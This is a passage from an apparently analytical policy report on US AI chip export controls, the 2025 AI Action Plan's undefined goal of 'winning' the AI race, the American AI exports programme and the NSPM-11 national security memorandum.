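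Officials set no target for how much of the world's AI should use American technology. The quotas only set a maximum, so a country could comply without buying anything. A government that reached its quota might buy Chinese chips for its next data centre, so keeping to the quota could work against the aim of having the world's AI run on American technology.

The administration said large projects would go through approved operators. It expected the 7 per cent allowance to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips", but only a very large company could place that many in one country, since 200,000 chips there would require nearly 2.9 million in all. A smaller company could place 200,000 only by spreading them across several countries, and no more than a quarter of its computing power could go to the middle group.

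### 2027 and after

The national quotas and the limits for nationally approved companies both ran to the end of 2027. For later years, the Bureau would review the national quotas annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The rule's operative text does not list what the departments should consider, such as China's progress, the number of smuggled chips or the buyers' conduct. It also does not provide a default quota for 2028 if they failed to agree. The review was a way to set the next quotas and gave no indication of when quotas would become unnecessary.

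The percentages for universally approved companies had no end date. According to the fact sheet, the Bureau would grant the status on a "global and enduring basis", which would let these companies plan for the long term. Licences for individual shipments of these chips would generally last only one year instead of the usual four, so companies that relied on them would have to keep applying for new ones.

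The rule also lists the 18 allies in the top group by name, without criteria for membership. The Bureau could have amended the list, but it did not say on what grounds it would add a country. A second list, for countries that had given assurances to the United States, was empty when the Bureau published the rule. A place on it would have raised a country's quota without admitting it to the top group. Poland could have aligned its export controls with Washington's, secured its data centres and removed its Chinese equipment, and still have had no claim to the treatment that Germany received.

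If the United States or a partner country withdrew from their agreement, the Bureau could revoke the national approvals of companies in the partner country. It could also revoke a company's status worldwide if the company broke the conditions.

The rule's preamble cites the Export Control Reform Act for the principle that national security requires the United States to maintain its technological leadership, a requirement with no end date. In effect, the Bureau described a condition to maintain without saying what would make it safe to stop. The rule could also be read as a holding measure from an administration about to leave, since the Bureau delayed compliance, invited comments and cited the Act's requirement that rules have "the flexibility to be adapted". The quotas do look provisional, but the percentages and the ranking of countries look permanent.

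### Would partners turn to China?

Critics objected most to the rule's treatment of the middle group. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued on the day of the announcement that the rule pressed countries to choose between the United States and China. He said many might choose China because only the United States was threatening to cut them off. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided and denied that it would improve American security. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would lose confidence in American supply and that China could repeat its success in selling 5G networks.

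Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS analysis, called the rule possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". Earlier export controls on chips had targeted China and a small number of other countries. The new controls also determined how many chips a friendly country could import, where its companies could install them and how they had to guard them. Harithas warned of "strategic drift" in the subtitle. The European Commission also objected to the rule, which split the EU's single market between two groups of countries, and said that sales of advanced chips to the EU were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

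Supporters replied that computing power was where the United States had influence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* argued that every major AI company in every country was short of computing power, so controlling chips was the most promising way to steer AI power towards the United States and its partners. The AI company Anthropic also backed the rule, but in April 2025 it asked for the rule to allow more chips for middle-group countries with secure data centres and to lower the limit on small orders, which smugglers could combine.

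The threat that countries would turn to China depended on China having chips to sell, and in 2025 it had few. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of the Bureau, told a House committee in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. Even if Huawei had exported every one, they would have filled the ordinary quotas of only four countries, and Huawei's chips were slower than Nvidia's best. In the short run, then, the rule's defenders had the stronger argument, because countries that resented their quotas had no adequate alternative supplier.

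Their reply is weaker for a system meant to last. The longer the United States rationed chips, the more reason its partners would have to pay for an alternative, and the more time China would have to build one. A quota through 2027 might have pushed few governments toward other suppliers, but a permanent 7 per cent ceiling would give every middle-group government a permanent reason to look for them. The rule's chances of success therefore depended partly on how long it would last, which the Bureau had written least about.

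Nvidia's criticism of the rule was easier to dismiss as self-interest than Microsoft's. While Nvidia could sell every advanced chip it made, a quota in India mainly changed who received the chips, but it would cost Nvidia much more once supply exceeded demand in the top group. Microsoft was an obvious candidate for universal approval and might have gained from limits on smaller foreign rivals.

### Rescission by press release

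When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, Kessler told his enforcement officials not to enforce it. In its press release, the Bureau promised to publish a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement rule later (Kirkland & Ellis, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The repeal then appeared in the government's regulatory agenda under the rule's old identification number, with "Rescinding" added before the rule's title (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

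According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Bureau's reasons were that the restrictions stifled innovation, made it harder to sell abroad and damaged diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. eNCA's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips*, a South African news report, described the decision as a response to countries that felt shut out. Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. He kept the distinction between the two groups but dropped the quotas on how much computing power each trusted country could have.

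The rule caused confusion because its text stayed in the regulations. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved this requirement into its worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied. The Bureau therefore enforced the same provision on sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in India but not on sales to an Indian company there.

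### Third countries since May 2025

No worldwide system replaced the quotas. Older licence requirements still applied to many countries, including much of the Middle East. Buyers in most of Europe and Latin America could import chips without a licence unless they belonged to a company from China or another embargoed country. The administration negotiated case by case for the largest projects in the Gulf. The terms for supplying the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

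The diffusion rule required security and political alignment from foreign buyers, but not investment. For the Emirates, the terms of access included investment to help build the American lead. Tom's Hardware calculated that such terms would double the cost of chips for other countries. A government would have to raise twice the capital, but the burden would be less than double because it would get an asset in return for its investment.

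Early in 2026 Commerce tried to turn these deals into a general policy. Its draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March. The conditions grew with the size of the project:

- For up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the Bureau would use a faster procedure.
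- For medium-sized projects, the buyer would need clearance before the exporter applied for a licence. It might also have to disclose its business activities and accept American inspectors.
- For 200,000 or more chips under one operator in one country, the foreign government would have to negotiate security assurances, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

A GB300 is at least two and a half times as powerful as an H100 on Commerce's measure. The top band therefore began at the equivalent of more than half a million H100s, well above the 320,000 that the diffusion rule had allowed a nationally approved company. The draft was looser than Biden's rule because a buyer willing to meet the conditions would have faced no fixed maximum. It was stricter for close allies. According to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, Biden had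 exempted them from most restrictions, but the new plan would have covered them.

Commerce denied that it was bringing back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It then withdrew the draft rule, entitled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). An administration official told Bloomberg that discussions had been preliminary (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to combine global AI dominance with national security. If so, officials had not settled which foreign countries should have large amounts of computing power, or on what terms. Meanwhile, the administration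 was promoting exports of American AI systems under the Action Plan, and in January it had changed its policy on chip sales to China.

The November 2026 rule finally repealed the quotas, the percentages and the two kinds of data-centre approval that depended on them. Morrison Foerster noted that it also abolished the control on model weights. The new limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies applies worldwide, but for sales to other customers the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to country lists. It restored the licence requirements that had applied before January 2025 and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would divert chips elsewhere.

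All five had been in Biden's middle group, but the Bureau now singled them out for the risk of smuggling and gave them no numerical quota. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States from the new country requirement if exporters reported the sales, so an American company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption preserves the old hierarchy's preference for American owners in third countries, but without requiring them to keep any share of their chips at home.

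Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025) predicted that the concerns behind the diffusion rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. This was true of smuggling and Chinese access to computing power, but the administration dropped the attempt to set how computing power should be divided among friendly countries and did not replace it with another distribution.

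Singapore responded to its new status by defending its reputation as a "trusted international business hub". Its government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws and was discussing the measure with American officials, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau gave the Secretary of Commerce a way to add countries to the list and threatened import restrictions against those that tolerated evasion. The Bureau did not state there how far Singapore would have to reduce the risk of diversion to get off the list.

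## What does the 2025 AI Action Plan mean by winning?

The Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", ten weeks after Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. They called the plan "our roadmap to victory", but they described victory in several ways and gave no test for when the United States had achieved it.

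### The origin of "unquestioned and unchallenged"

The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The sentence comes word for word from Executive Order 14177 of 23 January 2025, the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), where Trump was writing about quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as well as AI. The plan's quotation replaces those two fields with an ellipsis, so "these fields" in the next sentence seems to refer to AI alone.

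The phrase does not appear in Trump's (2025) *Letter to Michael Kratsios* of 26 March, which set the science adviser's agenda. Trump asked how the country could secure its position as "the unrivaled world leader" in technologies such as AI, and wrote of maintaining "our technological supremacy". He did not explain these terms either.

On the same day as the order on the council, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which commissioned the plan. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI to promote national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing (Federal Register, 2025). It defines AI by reference to an existing law but does not define dominance. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve the policy.

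The two orders make different assumptions about whether the United States is already dominant, since one aims to achieve dominance and the other to sustain it. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio used both ideas in one paragraph, writing that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" and that Trump has called on it to "retain dominance". Kratsios later told the Senate Commerce Committee that America had held a comfortable lead in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. By his account, the country was defending a shrinking lead, though even a comfortable lead is less than dominance.

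Of the four verbs the two orders use about dominance, only "achieve" describes something that can be finished. A country can maintain, sustain or enhance its dominance indefinitely. Biden's aim in NSM-25, to "preserve and expand" American advantages, was also open-ended. The advisory council, by contrast, expires in January 2027 unless Trump extends it.

The word "unchallenged" makes the goal harder to reach. The United States could lead in AI while China kept competing, but American dominance would be unchallenged only if China gave up or fell so far behind that competing was pointless. The plan does not explain how American policy would produce either result.

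### Standards, advantage and a golden age

The 2025 AI Action Plan predicts in its introduction that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. It says winning will also usher in "a new golden age" for the American people. The plan's recommendations support all of these outcomes, and some would produce useful measurements.

| What winning would bring | Main policies | What officials would measure | Target |
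|---|---|---|---|
| American standards worldwide | Export packages, support for open models, diplomacy in standards bodies | Use of foreign AI systems and the state of international competition | None |
| Economic and military advantage | Data centres, electricity, chip factories, military adoption, export controls | How far American and foreign security agencies have adopted AI | None |
| A golden age | Automated laboratories, scientific datasets, training for workers | Productivity on realistic tasks, jobs and wages | None |

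An ecosystem could be the largest by revenue, users, computing power or number of developers, and the officials did not choose among these. The largest ecosystem also may not set the standards. A week after the plan came out, Kratsios discussed it with Gregory Allen at a Washington event, recorded in full in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). Allen pointed out that some American companies had already agreed to follow a European Union code of practice for AI. Kratsios called the EU's tactics unfortunate and said American companies wanted access to a big market. By his account, the EU could impose rules on the world's leading AI companies because it had many customers, so a country with the best AI industry may still see its companies follow another government's rules.

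The 2025 AI Action Plan's policies for military advantage include its closest thing to a measure of winning. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile security services had adopted AI tools, and adjust their own efforts accordingly. This responds to Paul Scharre's worry about slow military adoption. But the comparison would show only who was ahead, and the plan does not specify how large an advantage would be enough or what it should prevent a rival from doing. To prepare for war, the plan recommends agreements that would give the military priority access to commercial computing power during "a significant conflict". The White House's official web summary, *AI Action Plan*, describes the expected benefits as "economic and security" instead of the plan's "economic and military".

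The golden age comes closest of the three pictures to an end-state because it describes how people would live as well as where the country would rank. The officials expected an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once, with new drugs and materials, new forms of education, and the text of ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. They defined the golden age as one of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", the same three purposes that Trump had listed in Executive Order 14179. The last two largely repeat the picture of economic and military advantage, so human flourishing is the new element.

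To promote flourishing, the AI Action Plan recommends measures such as automated laboratories and a programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. It promises that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. It also calls for money to retrain people who lose jobs to AI, and for a research centre at the Labor Department to study AI's effects and plan for a range of scenarios. Officials would therefore learn if wages fell or jobs disappeared, but the plan does not count either outcome against a claim to have won.

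It is also unclear why a golden age should depend on winning. A patient benefits from a new drug whether or not her country had the largest AI ecosystem when researchers discovered it. In April, Kratsios (2025) gave a different account in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, saying that such an age was possible "only if we choose it" and that progress took effort and collective choice. The best argument for such a link is that a country dependent on a rival's AI could lose the benefits if the rival cut off access or used the technology against it. That is a good reason to avoid dependence, but a country can do so without dominating anyone.

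### The plan for allies and adversaries

The 2025 AI Action Plan discusses other countries mostly in its third pillar, on diplomacy and security. It says the United States must turn its present advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while preventing adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. Of the pillar's sixteen recommendations, seven concern export controls and other ways of protecting technology, and only one concerns exports.

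**Exports to allies.** The United States would offer its full technology stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The diffusion rule had limited how much computing power most friendly countries could import, but the plan calls leaving this demand unmet an "unforced error" that would send buyers to rivals. Members would have to meet American security requirements. The plan does not propose joint decision-making or indicate what a member could do if it disagreed with Washington. Its stated concern is that allies might become dependent on an adversary's technology, and it would have them build on American technology instead. The State Department has since brought partner countries together in a group called Pax Silica, which it expanded in June 2026, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

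**International bodies.** The AI Action Plan lists six organisations that have proposed rules or strategies for AI, including the United Nations, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union. It says too many of these efforts have involved burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to advocate in these bodies for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is a much smaller role for international governance than in NSM-25, where Biden made effective global norms half of his standard for success. The plan does not name any rule that these bodies should adopt, so it would be hard to tell whether the diplomacy had worked.

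The AI Action Plan proposed tightening controls on chips by using features of the chips themselves to verify that they had not moved to "countries of concern", and by having intelligence agencies help find smuggled ones. It also proposed new controls on the components of chip-making machines. The United States and its allies already controlled the main machines but did not control many of their parts. Kratsios told Allen that some of these parts are American, which allows Washington to apply its rules to a whole machine made abroad.

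The Action Plan also expects allies that join the alliance not to sell China what the United States won't. If they do, it recommends that Washington use secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its trade with a third country, and its rules on foreign goods that depend on American technology. Some members would therefore be in the alliance partly to avoid penalties.

It remains unclear how far behind China is meant to be. Kratsios said that the most advanced chips should not go to China, but that the United States was "not necessarily cutting everything off". He called the policy a "balancing act". The administration later approved licences for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, though delivery was not confirmed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

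Under the AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The plan says that because America leads in AI, the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future".

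This is the plan's most concrete use for a lead. Suppose an American model can find and exploit flaws in the software of water utilities, and a hostile government is a year behind. The utilities then have about a year to repair the flaws. Officials could estimate how long repairs take and work out how large a lead they needed. But the reasoning also assumes that rivals will soon match any American capability, which is hard to reconcile with unchallenged dominance. The officials did not develop this reasoning into a standard. Kratsios said that evaluating such risks could not be the "dominant driving force" of AI policy, as he believed it had been under Biden.

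**Biosecurity.** Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse to supply dangerous sequences. The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and for enforcing this rather than relying on promises. It also seeks help from "allies and partners" to ensure international adoption as the measures mature. Such screening is a lasting condition that observers could check. It would need wide participation, since a buyer whom one company refuses can try another abroad. China has large gene-synthesis companies, but the plan doesn't propose a way to bring them in.

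### The American AI Exports Program

The export recommendation has gone furthest towards becoming a working programme. Kratsios traced the idea to Trump's first term, when he travelled the world trying to persuade ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American officials thought the Western alternatives were better, but Kratsios found that many ministers would not buy them because the United States could not put together suitable export packages. He feared a more serious version of this problem with AI, because governments would feed tax and health records into the models that ran their public services, and those models might come from an adversary.

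Allen asked why American companies needed help when customers were already queuing for their products. Kratsios answered that a technology minister in a small country could not compare cloud providers, models and applications as easily as a large American company can. He also wanted the government's export and development banks, which were used to financing aircraft and ports, to learn to finance AI.

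Trump ordered the AI exports programme in Executive Order 14320 on the day the plan appeared. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it was meant to advance American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. Commerce launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the order's 90-day deadline, but the next steps were slower. In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* described delays and some confusion in the rollout. Commerce accepted proposals from April to June.

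Applicants had to form consortia that could supply every layer of the stack. Commerce excluded Chinese companies and technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by the deadline. David Fogel of the Commerce Department said this was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), which also reported officials' concerns about having too few staff.

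On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the scheme, which it had renamed the American SI Exports Program. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". Packages that buyers choose get faster reviews of export licences and priority when the government refers projects for federal financing. A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. In that phase companies can apply with a single deal and need to supply only the layers it requires, not the complete package that Kratsios thought had given Huawei its advantage.

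The figures of 78 and 33 are counts of sellers. Officials would need to know how many buyers had signed contracts, and how many of those would otherwise have bought Chinese systems or nothing, to judge whether the programme was helping the United States to win. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. This is a real possibility with Salesforce, the business software company that leads one of the 33 consortia. Stan reports that the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A sale to one of those governments might benefit Salesforce without changing whose technology the country uses.

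Some very large sales are proceeding through agreements between governments. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an arrangement with Qatar allowing exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Such demand supports Allen's doubt that American technology needs much promotion, at least among rich buyers. Poorer countries will be a more useful test of the programme, because financing could decide whether their governments buy American technology, buy Chinese technology or wait.

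### "Just like we won the space race"

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio gave one historical example of winning when they wrote that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Trump had already told Kratsios in his letter that the Apollo programme "won us the space race". Companies took up the comparison, and in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the American Edge Project, an industry group, called this "our moonshot moment".

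The race to the Moon had a clear finish. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 met that goal in July 1969. Anyone could check whether it had been met on time, and a Soviet landing the following year would not have changed the result.

Winning the race to the Moon also allowed the United States to stop racing. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970 and flew its last Apollo mission to the Moon in December 1972. In July 1975, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and their crews shook hands. Winning did not give the United States control of the Moon, because both countries had agreed in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty that no nation could claim it.

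The contest in the Action Plan has very little in common with the race to the Moon. A country that has the largest AI ecosystem in 2027 can lose that position in 2028. The officials also expected the winner to set standards for everyone else, which the Moon landing did not allow the United States to do. Kratsios's memories of Huawei are a better guide to the contest he had in mind. Telecommunications companies keep competing for customers, and a company that wins a contract has to compete again when the equipment needs replacing.

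The comparison may have been meant only to convey urgency, as it was in Trump's letter. But the history of Apollo weakens the argument that a technology race cannot have a defined finish. The Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and put the first person in orbit when Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson, in April 1961, to find a space project with dramatic results that the United States could win. Kennedy chose the Moon as the finish line because it was far enough away for the Americans to catch up, and Trump's officials could have chosen a finish line for AI.

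### Eighty per cent of what?

Six weeks before the plan appeared, Sacks said that winning could be measured by market share. At an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 10 June 2025, he said that if American technology was "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won", as MeriTalk reported. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that if Huawei was everywhere in five years with 80 per cent of the market, "that means we lost".

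Sacks's statement is more definite than anything in the plan, since it has a number and a date, June 2030. His use of "say" shows that he meant the number as an illustration, and he left open what a 60 per cent share would mean. He also used a different measure at a conference in Pittsburgh on 15 July, where he spoke of American companies having 80 per cent of the AI market, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

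The two versions can give different results, because a country could have an 80 per cent share at one layer of the stack and much less at another. A Brazilian company that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in its own data centre would count fully towards Sacks's first target, since all of its computing power is American technology. In a measure of the market for AI models, the same company would count for China.

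The United States had probably won on chips before Sacks set his test. Huawei was expected to make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone was selling millions. On that measure, Sacks's target would require the United States to maintain its existing position for five years, and he did not suggest that it could relax its effort after that.

If export controls keep American chips out of China, every Chinese data centre counts against the American share. American technology can then reach 80 per cent only if China has less than a fifth of the world's computing power. Otherwise, the United States would have to sell chips to China to win. Sacks did not spell out this implication, but he recognised the conflict in general terms. He said he did not want advanced chips to reach adversaries, "but we also have to care about market share". He also wanted a large gap between American and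 Chinese computing power, which is a separate measure from America's share of the world total.

Other officials adopted market share as the test. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told a conference on 16 September 2025 that winning came down to market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The next day he said that "the metric is market share", covering chips, models and applications. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that people who talk about the race rarely describe a finish line, and that such a share would be difficult to calculate. Kratsios went further, telling Allen that "Everyone in the world should be using our technology", which taken literally means a 100 per cent share. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Rubio wanted to ensure that the world "continues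 to run on American technology", which implies that it already does.

Officials have since warned about losing the race more often than they have defined winning it. In January 2026 Sacks said that 1,200 different state laws on AI could make America lose, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked first on a website-building test and scored at or near the frontier on other tests. Sacks criticised bans on data centres and a push to require federal agencies' approval of models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

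A benchmark result is evidence of quality. Quality may affect market share later, but it is not the measure Sacks had proposed a year earlier. Without an agreed measure, an official can present almost any Chinese success as a sign of impending defeat and blame any regulation he dislikes. Officials have not presented American successes as bringing victory closer. When Fogel announced that applications to the export programme were three times what was expected, he still described AI as "a race America has to win".

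### What a search of the text shows

The plan never uses the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence." Researchers use the first for AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and the second for AI that far surpasses them. These ideas would give the race a more obvious finish. If the first country to build such a system gained a decisive and permanent advantage, winning would mean building it first, and market share would hardly matter.

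Sacks rejected that picture soon after the plan came out. In August 2025 he wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, and that fears of a single model dominating all the others had proved wrong. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). If AI is an ordinary competitive industry, as he saw it, market share is a sensible measure. But the plan makes no provision for one company or country pulling far ahead, even though Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change.

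The plan also never uses the word "negotiation". It uses "treaty" once, in recommending that groups of willing countries control exports together without relying solely on "multilateral treaty bodies". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarised the plan as seeking supremacy in a race with China, which is a fair reading, although the plan names China in only a few places. It discusses China's fast-growing electricity grid, censorship in Chinese models and Chinese companies' influence on international standards, but does not describe any agreement the United States would want with the Chinese government. It also sets no date for reviewing the pursuit of dominance and no condition for relaxing it.

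There is a reasonable defence of these omissions. The officials wrote that their goals were for "near-term execution", and Kratsios told Allen that the administration had chosen to write an action plan instead of another strategy. Allen, who had worked on strategy at the Pentagon, praised the choice because government strategies are usually wish lists. An agency can speed up permits for data centres without knowing how the rivalry with China will end. The defence is weaker for the export controls and the "enduring" alliance, because officials have to decide how much to demand of other countries and for how long.

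A search of later government texts would often find "superintelligence" because Trump signed an order renaming AI on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, when Trump called the new term "much more accurate". He added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

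The Action Plan admits that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and preparations for responding when systems fail. Its main reason for the research is that the armed forces and other security agencies could then use AI more fully where lives are at stake.

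## What have the strategy documents issued since the Action Plan added?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11 to replace Biden's national security memorandum, which he had left in force for more than sixteen months. The new memorandum applies to what he calls the national security enterprise, which comprises the Defense Department (the Department of War, as his administration calls it), the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a security role. In it he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

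The race in the Action Plan was largely commercial, and officials described winning it in terms of market share. NSPM-11 is about what American soldiers and intelligence officers will be able to do that their opponents can't. Since November 2025 the administration has also issued shorter texts on science, military AI, model testing and the name of the technology, and some of them give other reasons for wanting a lead.

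### What the security agencies would do with AI

Trump's policy, as published by the White House, has four headings. Under "adoption", agencies must give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under "adaptation", they should customise commercial and open-source systems, and build their own where nothing on the market is suitable. Under "assurance", systems must be reliable, controllable and impossible for a supplier to switch off. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads are answerable for how their people use AI, and agencies may not use it for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

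Trump expected AI to protect troops, make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, and maintain "technical overmatch", a military term for superiority an opponent cannot effectively counter. Of these aims, only overmatch requires a rival to be behind. A system that spots roadside bombs, for example, protects a convoy even if the Chinese army has one too.

The word "dominance" does not appear in the memorandum, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 uses it to head a list of achievements. One is a set of agreements in May with eight AI companies, which the *Fact Sheet* says made the American military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". The *Fact Sheet* therefore presented first place as an achievement on the same day that Trump promised to secure it.

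NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that their staff could use models as good as those on sale to the public. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had already told the Pentagon in January to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Officials can check whether they meet that target, which addresses Paul Scharre's complaint that the military adopts technology years late.

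But closing this gap only brings the agencies level with the public. A foreign army that can obtain the same commercial models, or open ones of similar quality, would be level too. Any advantage has to come from what the public lacks, such as classified data, secure computing facilities and trained staff. Trump ordered work on all of these, but he did not specify how much progress would give the agencies an advantage over anyone.

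### Decisive for what, and enduring for how long?

An advantage is decisive if it settles an outcome, so the word "decisive" could limit how large a lead the United States needs. Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" sets no limit. Planners could simulate one possible war, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, repeatedly with different assumptions about each side's AI. They might find a lead beyond which American forces usually win and better AI no longer changes the result. They might also find that no such lead exists because the side with the better AI runs out of missiles. Trump named no conflict, so planners cannot tell from the public text which one to simulate.

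"Enduring" removes the limit again, because rivals keep improving and the level of AI that would win a war this year may not win one in 2030. The two words are also awkward together, since the United States would hardly need to preserve an advantage that had already settled its rivalry with China.

Deterrence is the best way to reconcile "decisive" with "enduring". A country that could win any war at any time may never have to fight one, so "decisive" would describe its strength and "enduring" would describe how long it must keep that strength. The end-state would be a peace that rests on permanent American superiority. Trump did not put it this way in NSPM-11, but his National Security Strategy from the previous year contains a similar argument.

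Governments have stated such conditions precisely before. From 1889 until shortly before the First World War, British governments tried to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. Anyone with a list of the world's battleships could check whether they had succeeded. The standard had no end date, and Britain abandoned it when Germany built ships too quickly, settling in 1912 for a 60 per cent lead over the German fleet in the newest battleships. Unlike the British standard, the phrase "any and all adversaries" does not specify whether the United States must be stronger than each rival separately or than all of them together.

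"Enduring" has a more concrete meaning elsewhere in NSPM-11, where Trump wanted tools that would be available "when they matter most" and a supply chain that nobody could cut in wartime. He was mainly worried here about American companies. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

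*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the background dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the government no longer controls the core technology "even where it remains ahead". On his account, a few companies hold the American lead, and the government has to buy access to their technology.

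Copying is another threat to a lasting lead. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers companies help against "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone queries a model many times and trains another model on the answers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* links this to the White House's accusation in April that Chinese laboratories had sent millions of queries to American models. Such security work can slow copying but does not stop a rival from making the same advances independently.

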